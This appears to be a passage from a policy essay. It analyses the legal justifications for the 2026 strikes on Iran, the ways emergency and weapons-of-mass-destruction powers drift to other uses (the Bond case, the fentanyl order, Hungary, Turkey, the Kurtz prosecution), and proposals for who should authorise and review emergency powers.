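On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei in the opening strikes. D'Alessandra details the several reasons American officials gave. In January, when Iran's security forces were killing thousands of protesters, President Trump had promised the protesters that help was on its way. Shortly before the attack he warned that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States. When he announced the war, he spoke of ending the nuclear threat and weakening the armed groups that Iran supports. At various points he also called for regime change, though his defence secretary denied that this was the aim.

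On 2 March Rubio said that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would have retaliated against American forces, so the United States had struck first to protect them. He later withdrew this explanation. If it were enough to justify a strike, a country could gain a right to attack whenever its ally planned an unlawful war.

Ambassador Michael Waltz gave the formal justification in the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) to the Security Council, claiming self-defence on behalf of both the United States and Israel. He wrote that any judgement about the "imminence" of the threat had to account for decades of Iranian conduct, beginning with the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. According to Meletis (2026), Israel sent its own letter the same day, describing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes as a threat to Israel's existence.

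Six weeks later the State Department's legal adviser dropped imminence as a justification. His memorandum argued that the attack was part of an armed conflict that had been going on since at least June 2025. He wrote that a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show again, before each new operation, that it faces an imminent attack.

Official statements and intelligence also conflicted with the earlier reasons. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran could begin to develop an intercontinental missile before 2035 if it chose to. Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Trump had said the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the nuclear sites.

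A government can have several reasons for one war, and some of them are compatible. But the changes in these reasons make it harder to apply the Panel's criteria, because nobody can tell whether an attack was the minimum needed, or whether it succeeded, without knowing what it was for.

### Lawyers for and against

*Three independent justifications* makes the fullest case for the 2026 attack on Iran. It argues first that Iran and the groups it arms had been attacking Americans for decades, so the United States was already in a conflict and needed no new justification. Second, it argues that the threat was imminent in the broader sense, because a nuclear attack would be so destructive and Iran's air defences were unusually weak after the 2025 strikes. More tentatively, it argues that the killing of protesters may have justified a humanitarian intervention.

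In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, Finucane disputes the argument that an ongoing conflict can justify an attack. The rules for deciding whether a conflict exists determine when the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and civilians, not when governments may attack. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, but that did not make Russia's full-scale invasion lawful. Trump had also declared the 2025 war officially over, and the memorandum identified no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel since then.

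This objection is strong because the memorandum's view would allow two countries that had once exchanged fire and never made a lasting peace to attack each other years later without having to show any new danger. The memorandum also relies on a 2016 speech about fighting armed groups, which it extends to a war against a state.

Iran's weak air defences explain why February 2026 was a convenient time to attack, but they are not evidence that Iran was about to attack anyone. Chatham House notes that any right of humanitarian intervention, itself controversial, covers only an ongoing emergency. The killings of protesters had peaked a month before the strikes, and most lawyers think such an intervention needs the Security Council's authorisation anyway.

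### The human cost and the missing uranium

D'Alessandra reported that nearly 2,000 people had died across the region by late March 2026, including at least 13 American service members. According to Finucane, around 170 of the dead, most of them children, were in a school that American missiles hit. The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reports that Trump announced a document formally ending the war on 15 June. The peace did not last, and Nicastro's *Iran War Day 182* (2026) put the death toll at nearly 8,000 by late August. Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported more American strikes in November.

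The harm has spread well beyond Iran. In Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), an Iranian naval commander says the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil, is still closed, and that traffic through it has fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day. He has an interest in exaggerating Iran's control, but he also refers to an American naval blockade, and in December Iran's foreign minister was still offering terms to end the hostilities.

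The attacks did serious damage to Iran's nuclear programme. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating then. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* adds that nuclear facilities were hit again in 2026. Iran would probably need a long time to rebuild.

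Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since June 2025 or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In the quarter before November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. In March, Grossi had said that he assumed the uranium was still at Isfahan and hoped nobody had moved it.

According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

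The strikes therefore reduced what Iran could make at its known plants, but left other countries knowing much less about what it might do elsewhere. They may also have changed what Iran's leaders want. The leader who, according to American intelligence, had not authorised a weapon is dead, and his successors have seen that being close to a bomb did not protect the country. As in Iraq after 1981, some of them may conclude that only a finished weapon would protect it. There is no public evidence that they have decided to build one, and it is too early to say whether the attacks have made an Iranian bomb less likely.

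### Iran under the criteria

Iran's uranium was a serious enough danger in June 2025 to deserve the Security Council's attention. The American strikes that month were limited to three nuclear sites, which makes them easier to defend than the Israeli attacks on scientists and a television station. But the attack as a whole fails the test of last resort, because the United States was still negotiating with Iran and inspectors were due at a new plant the day the attack began. A 2015 agreement had tightly limited Iran's programme under inspection until Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, so there was good evidence that a milder measure could work.

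The 2026 war does worse on nearly every criterion. Its purpose kept changing. Omani mediators said that Iran had made important concessions and that talks would continue the following week. The State Department replies that years of negotiation had failed and that Iran was rebuilding under the protection of its missiles. That could justify pressure or a request to the Council. But the war killed thousands of people and closed a major shipping route, and it is very hard to call that the minimum needed against a country that was not enriching uranium.

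Buchanan and Keohane's contract might have allowed the 2025 attack but not the 2026 one. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement justifying the American strikes, so the United States could perhaps have found partners willing to share responsibility. In 2026 Spain restricted military cooperation, as Britain did at first, and other European leaders later refused to join the war. A government that had to recruit a diverse group of states before attacking would probably have failed to do so that year.

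A review afterwards would have been difficult in both cases, because reviewers would need to see the bombed sites and Iran will not let anyone in. In Iraq, the invading army controlled the country, so investigators could search it and establish that the weapons did not exist. A limited strike avoids the occupation that Banta warns about, but it leaves the attacked government in control of the evidence. States that want a review would have to secure access for inspectors before the bombing, and if they could do that, they would have much less reason to bomb.

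## How powers granted against catastrophe get used for other things

American officials changed their reasons for attacking Iran several times within a few weeks in 2026. Governments can also start using domestic powers for new purposes, usually more slowly and with less publicity. The threshold formula includes this risk as *A*, the harm from misuse, but the values of *A* so far have been invented. To estimate *A*, officials need to know how governments misuse such powers and how often.

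Officials can turn powers granted against catastrophe to other uses in at least four ways. They can stretch the definition of a threat to cover ordinary crimes, keep a power after the danger has passed, use its tools for an unrelated purpose, or exaggerate or invent a threat. Much of this involves no dishonesty. A prosecutor who charges a jealous wife under a chemical weapons law may sincerely want to protect her victim.

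### A chemical weapons law and a domestic quarrel

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her best friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. According to the Washington Post, Bond tried 24 times over several months to poison Haynes by putting chemicals on her doorknob, car and mailbox. Haynes's worst injury was a burn. Local prosecutors did not pursue charges and suggested that Haynes call federal officials. Postal inspectors then set up surveillance and identified Bond.

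Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon under a law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty against chemical warfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, the law counts as toxic any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. It makes exceptions for peaceful purposes such as farming and medicine, but none applied to Bond. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction, though it remarked that the definition could turn "each kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" into a weapons store.

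In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes Chief Justice Roberts's example of a parent whose children never clean the goldfish tank and who thinks of poisoning the fish with a few drops of vinegar. On the government's reading, that parent already possesses a chemical weapon. The majority held that the law could reach purely local crimes only if Congress had clearly said so. Three justices thought the law plainly covered Bond's conduct, but that the Constitution did not let Congress use a treaty to punish it. One of them, Justice Scalia, complained that the majority had rewritten the law and that nobody could now tell exactly what it prohibited.

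The prosecution did some good, since Bond had attacked Haynes two dozen times and the local authorities had not helped. Prosecutors are tempted to stretch a broad law when the wrong is real and that law is the one they have to hand. But an ordinary assault law would have been a much better fit for what Bond did.

Congress also had a reason to write the law broadly. If a law lists only certain chemicals, a weapon-maker can choose one that isn't on the list. The Reedley vials also went untested because a definition was too narrow. Lawmakers can reduce both problems by defining a weapon partly by its purpose or scale, such as an intent to harm many people, though prosecutors then have more to prove.

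### Fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction

On 15 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl and its "core precursor chemicals" as weapons of mass destruction. Fentanyl, a very strong painkiller that criminal groups also make and sell, killed more than 48,000 people in the United States in 2024, according to FDD's *Trump Signs Executive Order Designating Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). The order, the White House's *DESIGNATING FENTANYL AS A WEAPON OF MASS DESTRUCTION* (2025), gives three main reasons: the drug kills people in tiny doses, its profits pay for assassinations and terrorism, and organised enemies could use it in a large attack.

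Trump told the attorney general to pursue trafficking cases, with heavier sentences where appropriate, and told the State and Treasury departments to go after traffickers' assets and the banks that help them. The defence secretary and the attorney general were to decide whether the military should lend resources to law enforcement. The armed forces had to add fentanyl to their plans for chemical incidents at home. The Department of Homeland Security was to use intelligence on weapons of mass destruction to track smugglers.

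It was unclear at first how much this would change. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* (2025) notes that using a weapon of mass destruction can carry life imprisonment or the death penalty, and warns that prosecutors might bring such charges against dealers. But a president can't create a crime by order, and Trump's order requires agencies to follow existing law. After *Bond*, a court might well refuse to treat a street sale as the use of a weapon. Courts have much less control over military planning or intelligence collection, so the designation could have more effect there.

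Supporters think the label fits. In the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, the agency's head, Terrance Cole, calls fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case". Andrea Stricker of FDD, a Washington think tank, argues that skilled states or terrorists could use such drugs to kill large numbers of people, and that the order will provide more tools to stop them. The danger is real. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas containing relatives of fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died.

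But Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) points out that domestic and international law already allow governments to respond if someone uses fentanyl as a chemical weapon. The organization fears the order will lead to more military force against suspected criminals. By then American forces had attacked more than two dozen boats that they said were carrying drugs, killing at least 99 people. Brookings adds that many dealers are users who share drugs with friends, and that a friend who fears a terrorism charge may not call an ambulance. The order also gives only examples of the precursors it covers, so companies can't be sure which sales might get them into trouble.

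The case for the order combines two dangers that call for different measures. Overdoses kill tens of thousands of people a year, but these deaths result from a very large number of separate sales by dealers who want their customers to stay alive. Terrorists who attacked with fentanyl would be using it as a weapon, but the overdose deaths are no evidence that anyone is planning such an attack. When officials apply the threshold formula, they should not count overdose deaths as part of the loss that justifies measures against terrorism.

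The main argument for preventive coercion also applies poorly to overdoses. A government may have to act early against an epidemic weapon because it might not get a second chance. With fentanyl it can try a policy, count the deaths the following year, and change course. Plots involving weapons of mass destruction are very rare, so investigators can treat each one as an emergency, which they cannot do with every fentanyl sale. Brookings worries that if governments add more drugs to the category, controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons will weaken.

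### Emergencies that do not end

Powers against rare disasters are hard to end because a quiet period is only weak evidence of whether they work. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year, and a surveillance power may or may not reduce it to 0.1%. Ten years without an attack have a 99% probability if the power works and a 90% probability if it does nothing, so a quiet decade multiplies the odds that it works by only 1.1. That is too little to settle a dispute between supporters who say the power has kept everyone safe and opponents who say nobody was ever in danger.

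Hungary is a clear case of a government prolonging emergency powers. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares it with India, South Korea, Turkey and Venezuela. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study, Viktor Orbán's government kept the country under one state of emergency after another from 2015, sometimes several at once, citing first migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. The government also repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions to give itself more power and reduce oversight. Many of its new powers had nothing to do with the crisis at the time.

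In March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed Orbán to rule by decree with no end date. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* notes that the same law allowed prison sentences of up to five years for reporting about COVID-19. Parliament repealed the law that June but gave the government new powers to act in a medical crisis, which a count of formal repeals would miss.

Older democracies also prolong states of emergency. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counted 32 national emergencies in force in the United States in February 2020, the oldest about 40 years old. Presidents of both parties had renewed them. Declaring such an emergency lets a president choose from 136 special powers, though many declarations only keep economic sanctions in place.

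Exceptional powers can also become ordinary law. Fatsis argues in *When the Exception Makes the Rules* that England treated COVID-19 as a problem of public order from the start, and that this prepared the way for tougher policing laws. The timing fits, but ministers may have wanted stricter protest laws anyway. It is hard to tell whether a power is left over from a crisis or politicians would have introduced it without one.

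### Using the tools for something else

In July 2016 part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow the government. A state of emergency was a reasonable first response, but it lasted two years. During that time President Erdoğan's government purged the civil service, the courts and the universities, closed media outlets, and replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency while opponents had little freedom to campaign. According to African Arguments' *Coronavirus*, the government also used its emergency powers to replace 94 elected mayors in mainly Kurdish provinces, although the coup attempt had little to do with the Kurds.

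These powers can also be reused on a much smaller scale. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, called emergency services because his wife had died. The couple had been preparing an exhibition about genetically modified crops and kept a small laboratory at home. Police saw dishes of bacteria and told the FBI. Federal agents held Kurtz for 22 hours on suspicion of bioterrorism, searched his house in protective suits, and took away his computers, his manuscripts and his wife's body. Within about a week, state health officials found that nothing in the house was dangerous and that Kurtz's wife had died of natural causes.

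It was reasonable for officials to test bacteria found in a house where someone had just died. It is harder to see why they needed the manuscripts. But so far, the case was mainly a false alarm that experts had quickly cleared up.

The prosecution went on for almost four more years. A grand jury refused to bring bioterrorism charges but indicted Kurtz for mail and wire fraud, which carried up to 20 years in prison. According to CAA News Today's *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008), the charges concerned $256 worth of harmless bacteria he had obtained through Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh. Ferrell was seriously ill, and his family said that his illness and the stress of the case led him to plead guilty to a lesser offence. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the indictment against Kurtz as "insufficient on its face". As eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges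 in precedent-setting case* (2008) explains, this meant that the alleged acts would not have been a crime even if he had committed them all.

Investigators who look for a weapon and find another serious crime should not have to ignore it. The fraud in the Reedley case, for example, would have deserved prosecution however officials had discovered it. But federal prosecutors probably would not have spent years pursuing Kurtz over $256 worth of harmless bacteria if nobody had first suspected bioterrorism. Once officials have raised a public alarm, a conviction on any charge can make them look less mistaken.

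### Exaggerated and invented threats

Scripps News' *Trump declares fentanyl a 'weapon of mass destruction'* (2025) reported that Trump said "200 to 300,000 people die every year" when he signed the fentanyl order. That is four to six times the 2024 figure. The true number would already have justified a large public health effort, but exaggerating it makes harsher measures look justified on the same evidence.

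On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law, claiming to protect the country from "anti-state forces" that sympathised with North Korea. The army received orders to seize the parliament and election commission buildings, and a decree banned political activity. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted, and some soldiers hesitated. Members of parliament got in and voted to end martial law within hours, and Yoon later lost his office. His claim was easy to doubt because nobody had seen an invasion or an uprising.

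People would find it harder to doubt a president who claimed that a secret laboratory was about to release a germ. The evidence might come from one informant whose name the government could not publish, and seeing nothing unusual outside the laboratory would not disprove the claim. Officials can also spread a false alarm that they believe themselves, as the American analysts who trusted Curveball did. Whether the alarm was invented or mistaken, the public would need someone independent to see the evidence.

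### Does the power shrink back afterwards?

The best-known account of how crises enlarge governments is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the United States by the economist Robert Higgs. In a war or depression, people demand action and the government takes on new tasks. Afterwards it gives up only some of them, a pattern called the ratchet effect. Higgs thought the change in people's beliefs mattered as much as the new agencies and laws, because citizens who have lived with a power come to see it as normal. For example, American employers began withholding income tax from most workers' wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do.

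Suppose a government's spending would have grown from 100 to 110 over ten years of peace. Instead, a war pushes it to 180, and after the war it falls to 130. Spending has fallen by 50, but it is still 20 higher than it would have been. People will say the crisis powers went away if they look at the fall, and that they didn't if they look at the remaining 20. But nobody can observe the 110, because that decade of peace never happened.

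The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reply to the ratchet argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They point out that American governments have repeatedly given up harsh powers after a crisis. Courts regained their power to review detentions after the Civil War, and the government eventually released the Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War. Posner and Vermeule also ask why change should go only one way, since people can get used to freedom as easily as to control. When a power does survive, the crisis may have revealed a lasting need for it.

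The experience of other countries gives this reply some support. In the mid-1970s, Indira Gandhi's government in India used a state of emergency to limit judges' power to review emergency declarations, and a later government reversed the change. Kemp notes that the Roman Republic appointed dictators 95 times over about 300 years, each for a limited task and at most six months. He says they rarely abused the office, but that its misuse later marked the republic's descent into empire.

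Posner and Vermeule are persuasive about measures that many people can see and resent, such as mass detention, but less so about secret ones. After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies began secretly collecting records of millions of citizens' phone calls. Congress did eventually end the programme, but only in 2015, 14 years after it began and two years after Edward Snowden leaked its existence.

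How long a power is likely to last matters for the choice of measure. A raid on a laboratory is harsh, but it is over in a day and the neighbours notice it, whereas a register of purchases is mild but can last for decades, and officials can search it for other reasons. If misuse of a power does harm equivalent to one life a year, and parliament has a 50% chance of ending the power each year, the expected total is two lives. If the chance is only 5%, the total is 20. The register is usually still the better choice because it does so little harm at first, but some harm from its misuse should be expected.

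Kemp uses the term "Stomp Reflex" for politicians' tendency to strengthen the people at the top and restrict everyone else when a crisis begins. He cites research on disasters which finds that mass panic is rare and that people usually help each other, although leaders often expect the public to panic. He thinks panic among leaders is the greater danger. He also argues that intelligence agencies and technology companies favour surveillance because they gain data, money or influence from it. He notes that surveillance and the use of police and soldiers ranked among the seven least effective measures in a review of 20 kinds of measures against COVID-19.

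Kemp accepts that lockdowns saved millions of lives, so he does not object to all coercion. His example of a better response is Taiwan, where officials noticed the outbreak early through an online discussion and volunteers built apps showing where people could get masks. But Taiwan also enforced strict quarantines and used phone signals to check that people stayed at home. Taiwan's response is therefore better evidence that openness and coercion can work together than that a government can do without coercion.

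### What the statistics can and cannot show

About nine in ten national constitutions have rules for states of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016. With so many cases, researchers can look for patterns rather than rely on the most alarming examples.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney combined records of declared emergencies with yearly ratings of how democratic each country was, covering 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. The first version of their study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This figure accounts for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75%. Both versions covered the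 same countries and years, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how the researchers analyse the data.

Both figures are relative. If a democracy has a 4% chance of declining in a normal year, a 75% increase brings it to 7%. Most democracies under a state of emergency would still not decline that year.

A larger problem is that declining democracies may declare more emergencies. In a hypothetical group of 100 democracies, 20 are already in trouble. Among those 20, 40% declare an emergency and 40% decline, while both figures are 10% for the 80 healthy ones. Emergencies in this example have no effect on whether a country declines.

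| | Countries | Number that decline | Share that decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of emergency | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| No emergency | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |

Countries with an emergency are still 75% more likely to decline, but only because troubled countries declare more emergencies. Researchers can correct for this if they can measure the trouble in advance, but a leader's plan to weaken the courts may not appear in any data set. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the problem when they compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

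A study that counts only declared emergencies might also underestimate the damage, because it would treat years as normal when leaders took exceptional powers without declaring an emergency. India's government has done this with large numbers of presidential orders.

The five countries Dagan and Benvenisty studied show more clearly how emergencies help leaders weaken a democracy. All five had been stable democracies for at least 15 years before they declined. But Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries where democracy had declined, so their study cannot show how often emergencies lead to this. They accept that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

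In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined how often governments break their own constitutions when they declare or use an emergency. They judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about 13%. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules. Governments that needed a second chamber of parliament to approve the declaration were also more likely to break them, possibly because each added requirement is another rule they can violate.

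*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that the pattern reversed during the pandemic, with unlawful emergencies substantially more likely in democracies than in autocracies in 2020 and 2021. The risk was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Democratic governments may have ignored their normal procedures because they were in a hurry. But lawfulness is a poor measure of harm. A dictator whose constitution permits almost anything can lawfully jail critics, which does more harm than a democracy closing restaurants without the correct vote.

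*Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2022, published online in 2021), an earlier study by the same two researchers, tested whether emergency powers save lives in natural disasters, using data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily a government could declare an emergency and on the powers it gained, such as suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared deaths in disasters that affected similar numbers of people. More people died where constitutions gave governments more emergency power, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern.

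This design helps separate cause from effect, because democratic decline may lead governments to declare emergencies but does not cause earthquakes. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. However, they found no significant difference between cases in which a government declared an emergency and cases in which it did not. A difference would be expected if using the powers caused the deaths, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Countries with sweeping emergency provisions may also have worse rescue services or buildings, for reasons the researchers could not fully measure.

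Kemp cites this study as emerging evidence that emergency powers usually benefit governments instead of saving lives, but one correlation does not support so strong a conclusion. The study also concerns disasters that have already happened, whereas a power to search laboratories is meant to prevent one. Together, these studies are a good reason not to set the harm from misuse at zero, but they do not provide an estimate of it.

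### Signs that a power is drifting

People outside the government can often notice drift before a court rules on it. The table lists signs they can check and innocent explanations to rule out.

| Warning sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases concern the original danger | Yearly figures for searches and charges | Investigators found other serious crimes by chance |
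| The definition now covers common objects or ordinary crimes | New lists, official guidance and unusual prosecutions | A weapon-maker could easily avoid a narrow definition |
| Officials renew the power for a new reason | The original declaration and the renewal | The danger really has changed |
| A case continues after experts have cleared the suspect | Dates of test results and charges | Investigators have found new evidence |
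| Politicians quote losses far above official figures | Published statistics | Official figures miss some cases |
| Agencies that would use the power say they don't need it | Testimony and past policy reviews | The agencies are complacent |
| Officials use the power against journalists, judges, election staff or opposition politicians | Records of arrests, dismissals and closures | There is separate, strong evidence against that person |

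The fentanyl order had several of these signs from the beginning. The definition covered an ordinary, though very deadly, crime, and the president exaggerated the number of deaths. According to Brookings, agencies including the Drug Enforcement Administration had said during Trump's first term that their existing tools were adequate. These signs are a reason to ask for regular figures on how officials use the order, though they don't prove that officials will misuse it.

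How officials act after a false alarm is a better sign of drift than the number of false alarms. A large number is weak evidence because even careful and honest inspectors would usually find nothing, as nearly all the laboratories with hidden rooms in the earlier example were innocent. The power is probably still serving its purpose if officials apologise, pay for the damage and close the file, but probably not if they search the owner's computers for some other offence.

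Changes over time also show more than a single year's figures. Suppose 90% of a unit's searches begin with evidence about dangerous germs in its first year, and only 30% do five years later. Either the unit has run out of such threats to investigate or it has taken on other work. Outsiders can see this change only if the government publishes the figures, so a decision to stop publishing them deserves suspicion too.

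The last sign in the table is the most serious, because journalists, judges and opposition politicians are the people most likely to expose the other signs. Ordinary citizens can also recognise it quickly. In December 2024, South Koreans could see without secret intelligence that soldiers had no good reason to be in their parliament.

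## Who should authorise the action, for how long, and who reviews it

Journalists and voters may notice when officials misuse a power, but someone also needs the authority to stop them. In the laboratory case, the police can't fill this role because they raised the alarm and believe their own evidence. The Roman Republic had the same problem with its dictators, and required one person to grant emergency power and another to use it. The consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself, so he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real (Ackerman, 2004, *The Emergency Constitution*).

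Modern states can't easily replace their leaders in a crisis, so lawyers have looked for other ways to divide authority over emergency decisions. They disagree mostly about whether the executive, judges, legislators or the public should make the final decision.

### Trusting the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who doubt that emergency powers ratchet upwards, think judges and legislators should mostly accept the executive's decisions in an emergency. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises their argument that the executive assesses security threats better and can act faster, and that even when it errs, there is little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters on average. The last point is the strongest, since a judge unfamiliar with biological laboratories might stop a justified search as easily as an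 unjustified one.

Posner and Vermeule's *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) also criticises the argument that courts must be strict because frightened people support bad policies. Judges can be frightened too, so strict review is not necessarily calm.

However, the executive's better information helps only if the executive uses it honestly. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the west coast. Government lawyers had held back reports that contradicted the army, and a court threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983. On the day of the 1944 ruling, the justices held that the government could not detain citizens it admitted were loyal. According to *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004), about 61,000 such citizens were in camps at that point, and most had been there for about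 two years.

Courts could instead defer to the government's account at first, then end the power when the facts no longer support it. *Holmes on Emergencies* finds this approach in the opinions of Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He wrote the 1921 ruling that upheld rent control in Washington during a housing shortage after the First World War. Congress kept extending the law, and in 1924 he wrote that courts could ask whether the emergency still existed. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that courts should also stop deferring whenever there is reason to believe that officials are lying about or grossly exaggerating an emergency.

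This suits the laboratory case well, because a judge has little alternative to relying on the police before anyone has looked inside, but can expect much better evidence once inspectors have spent three days there.

### Breaking the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposes that officials who believe they must break the law in an extreme case should do so, admit it publicly, and ask the public to approve. The public might approve through a pardon, a new law, or a jury that refuses to convict. If it doesn't, the officials face punishment.

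This approach is attractive because it leaves the law unchanged. Justice Robert Jackson warned in his *Korematsu* dissent that a court which approves an emergency measure creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. Nobody can cite an admitted crime as a precedent in the same way. Officials who risk prison also have a strong reason to be sure of their evidence.

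Ackerman replies that lawbreaking may get out of control once officials treat it as a virtue, because they could stir up fear to win approval for more of it. Officials may also not confess. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies held suspects in secret prisons, used brutal interrogation methods and intercepted calls without warrants. The public learned of much of this through leaks, and the government insisted that it had acted lawfully. A majority might also approve crimes against an unpopular minority.

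Gross's proposal would therefore work best for a single visible act by someone willing to answer for it, such as an officer breaking down a door to stop a van from leaving with a weapon. However, most legal systems already allow officers to do that.

### Keeping to ordinary law

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks governments should act under law that courts can enforce, even in an emergency. He warns against legal "black holes", where a detainee has no legal protection, and "grey holes", where procedures exist but are too weak to restrain the government. A hearing might be a grey hole if the detainee can't learn the accusation. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse in one way, because they make arbitrary power look lawful.

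Tribe and Gudridge defend a similar position for the United States. They think setting aside ordinary constitutional law in a crisis would discard decades of careful thinking about rights just when people need it. They add that the most effective measures against terrorism may be dull ones, such as translating and comparing information, which require narrow permanent powers rather than sweeping powers for a few months.

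Ordinary law may not give a government the power it needs in a crisis. Judges who feel they can't refuse that power may then interpret the law more broadly to allow it, and the broader interpretation outlasts the crisis. Dyzenhaus answers that legislatures can create new procedures, as long as these give judges real control.

Britain's experience supports him in part. After September 2001, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled that this was discriminatory and disproportionate, because equally dangerous British suspects remained free. Parliament replaced the law three months later. But some of the men had spent three years in prison by then, and the ruling did not itself release them.

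### Rising majorities

Ackerman thinks that judges can't control a panic and that a legislature should have separate rules for emergencies. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. After that, it would need the legislature's approval to continue, by a larger majority each time. This table shows the votes needed in a legislature of 100 members, using his two-month intervals.

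| Period | Votes needed to continue | Members who could end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

A governing party with 55 seats could start the emergency alone, but after six months it would need 25 votes from its opponents. Ackerman expects this to make leaders use their powers more carefully from the beginning. The rule also helps legislators who are afraid of looking weak, because they can vote for the emergency when people are frightened and against it later.

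Minorities can't judge whether to renew the emergency without information, so opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee it. The committees would see all the government's documents immediately and decide how much to publish. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would report within a year.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. Parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days, and then for up to three months, by an ordinary majority. Later extensions need 60%. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have passed every extension without other parties' votes. More importantly, a strict procedure does little good if officials can get similar powers through an easier one. During COVID-19 the government never used the emergency provisions. It declared a "state of disaster" under an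 ordinary law that let a minister renew it every month without a vote, and the renewals continued for about two years.

Tribe and Gudridge doubt that Ackerman's rules would keep emergencies rare. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping centre, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it was not an emergency. They also point out that hundreds of days is not a short time, and that 21 members might lose patience before the danger ends or demand favours for their votes. Ackerman accepts that other countries could choose slower steps or a lower final majority.

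His system takes effect only after an actual attack, so it would not authorise the laboratory search, which would need a judge's approval under ordinary law. He requires an attack because, he argues, security services always describe threats as serious and label the evidence secret, so a leader could claim a "clear and present danger" at almost any time.

### Consensus and non-discrimination

Some emergency measures are meant to change a country permanently. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, argue that courts can accept such measures, but only if they have broad support across party lines and do not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. They would also keep time limits. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student loans fail their test, while President Bush's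 2008 rescue of the car industry passes.

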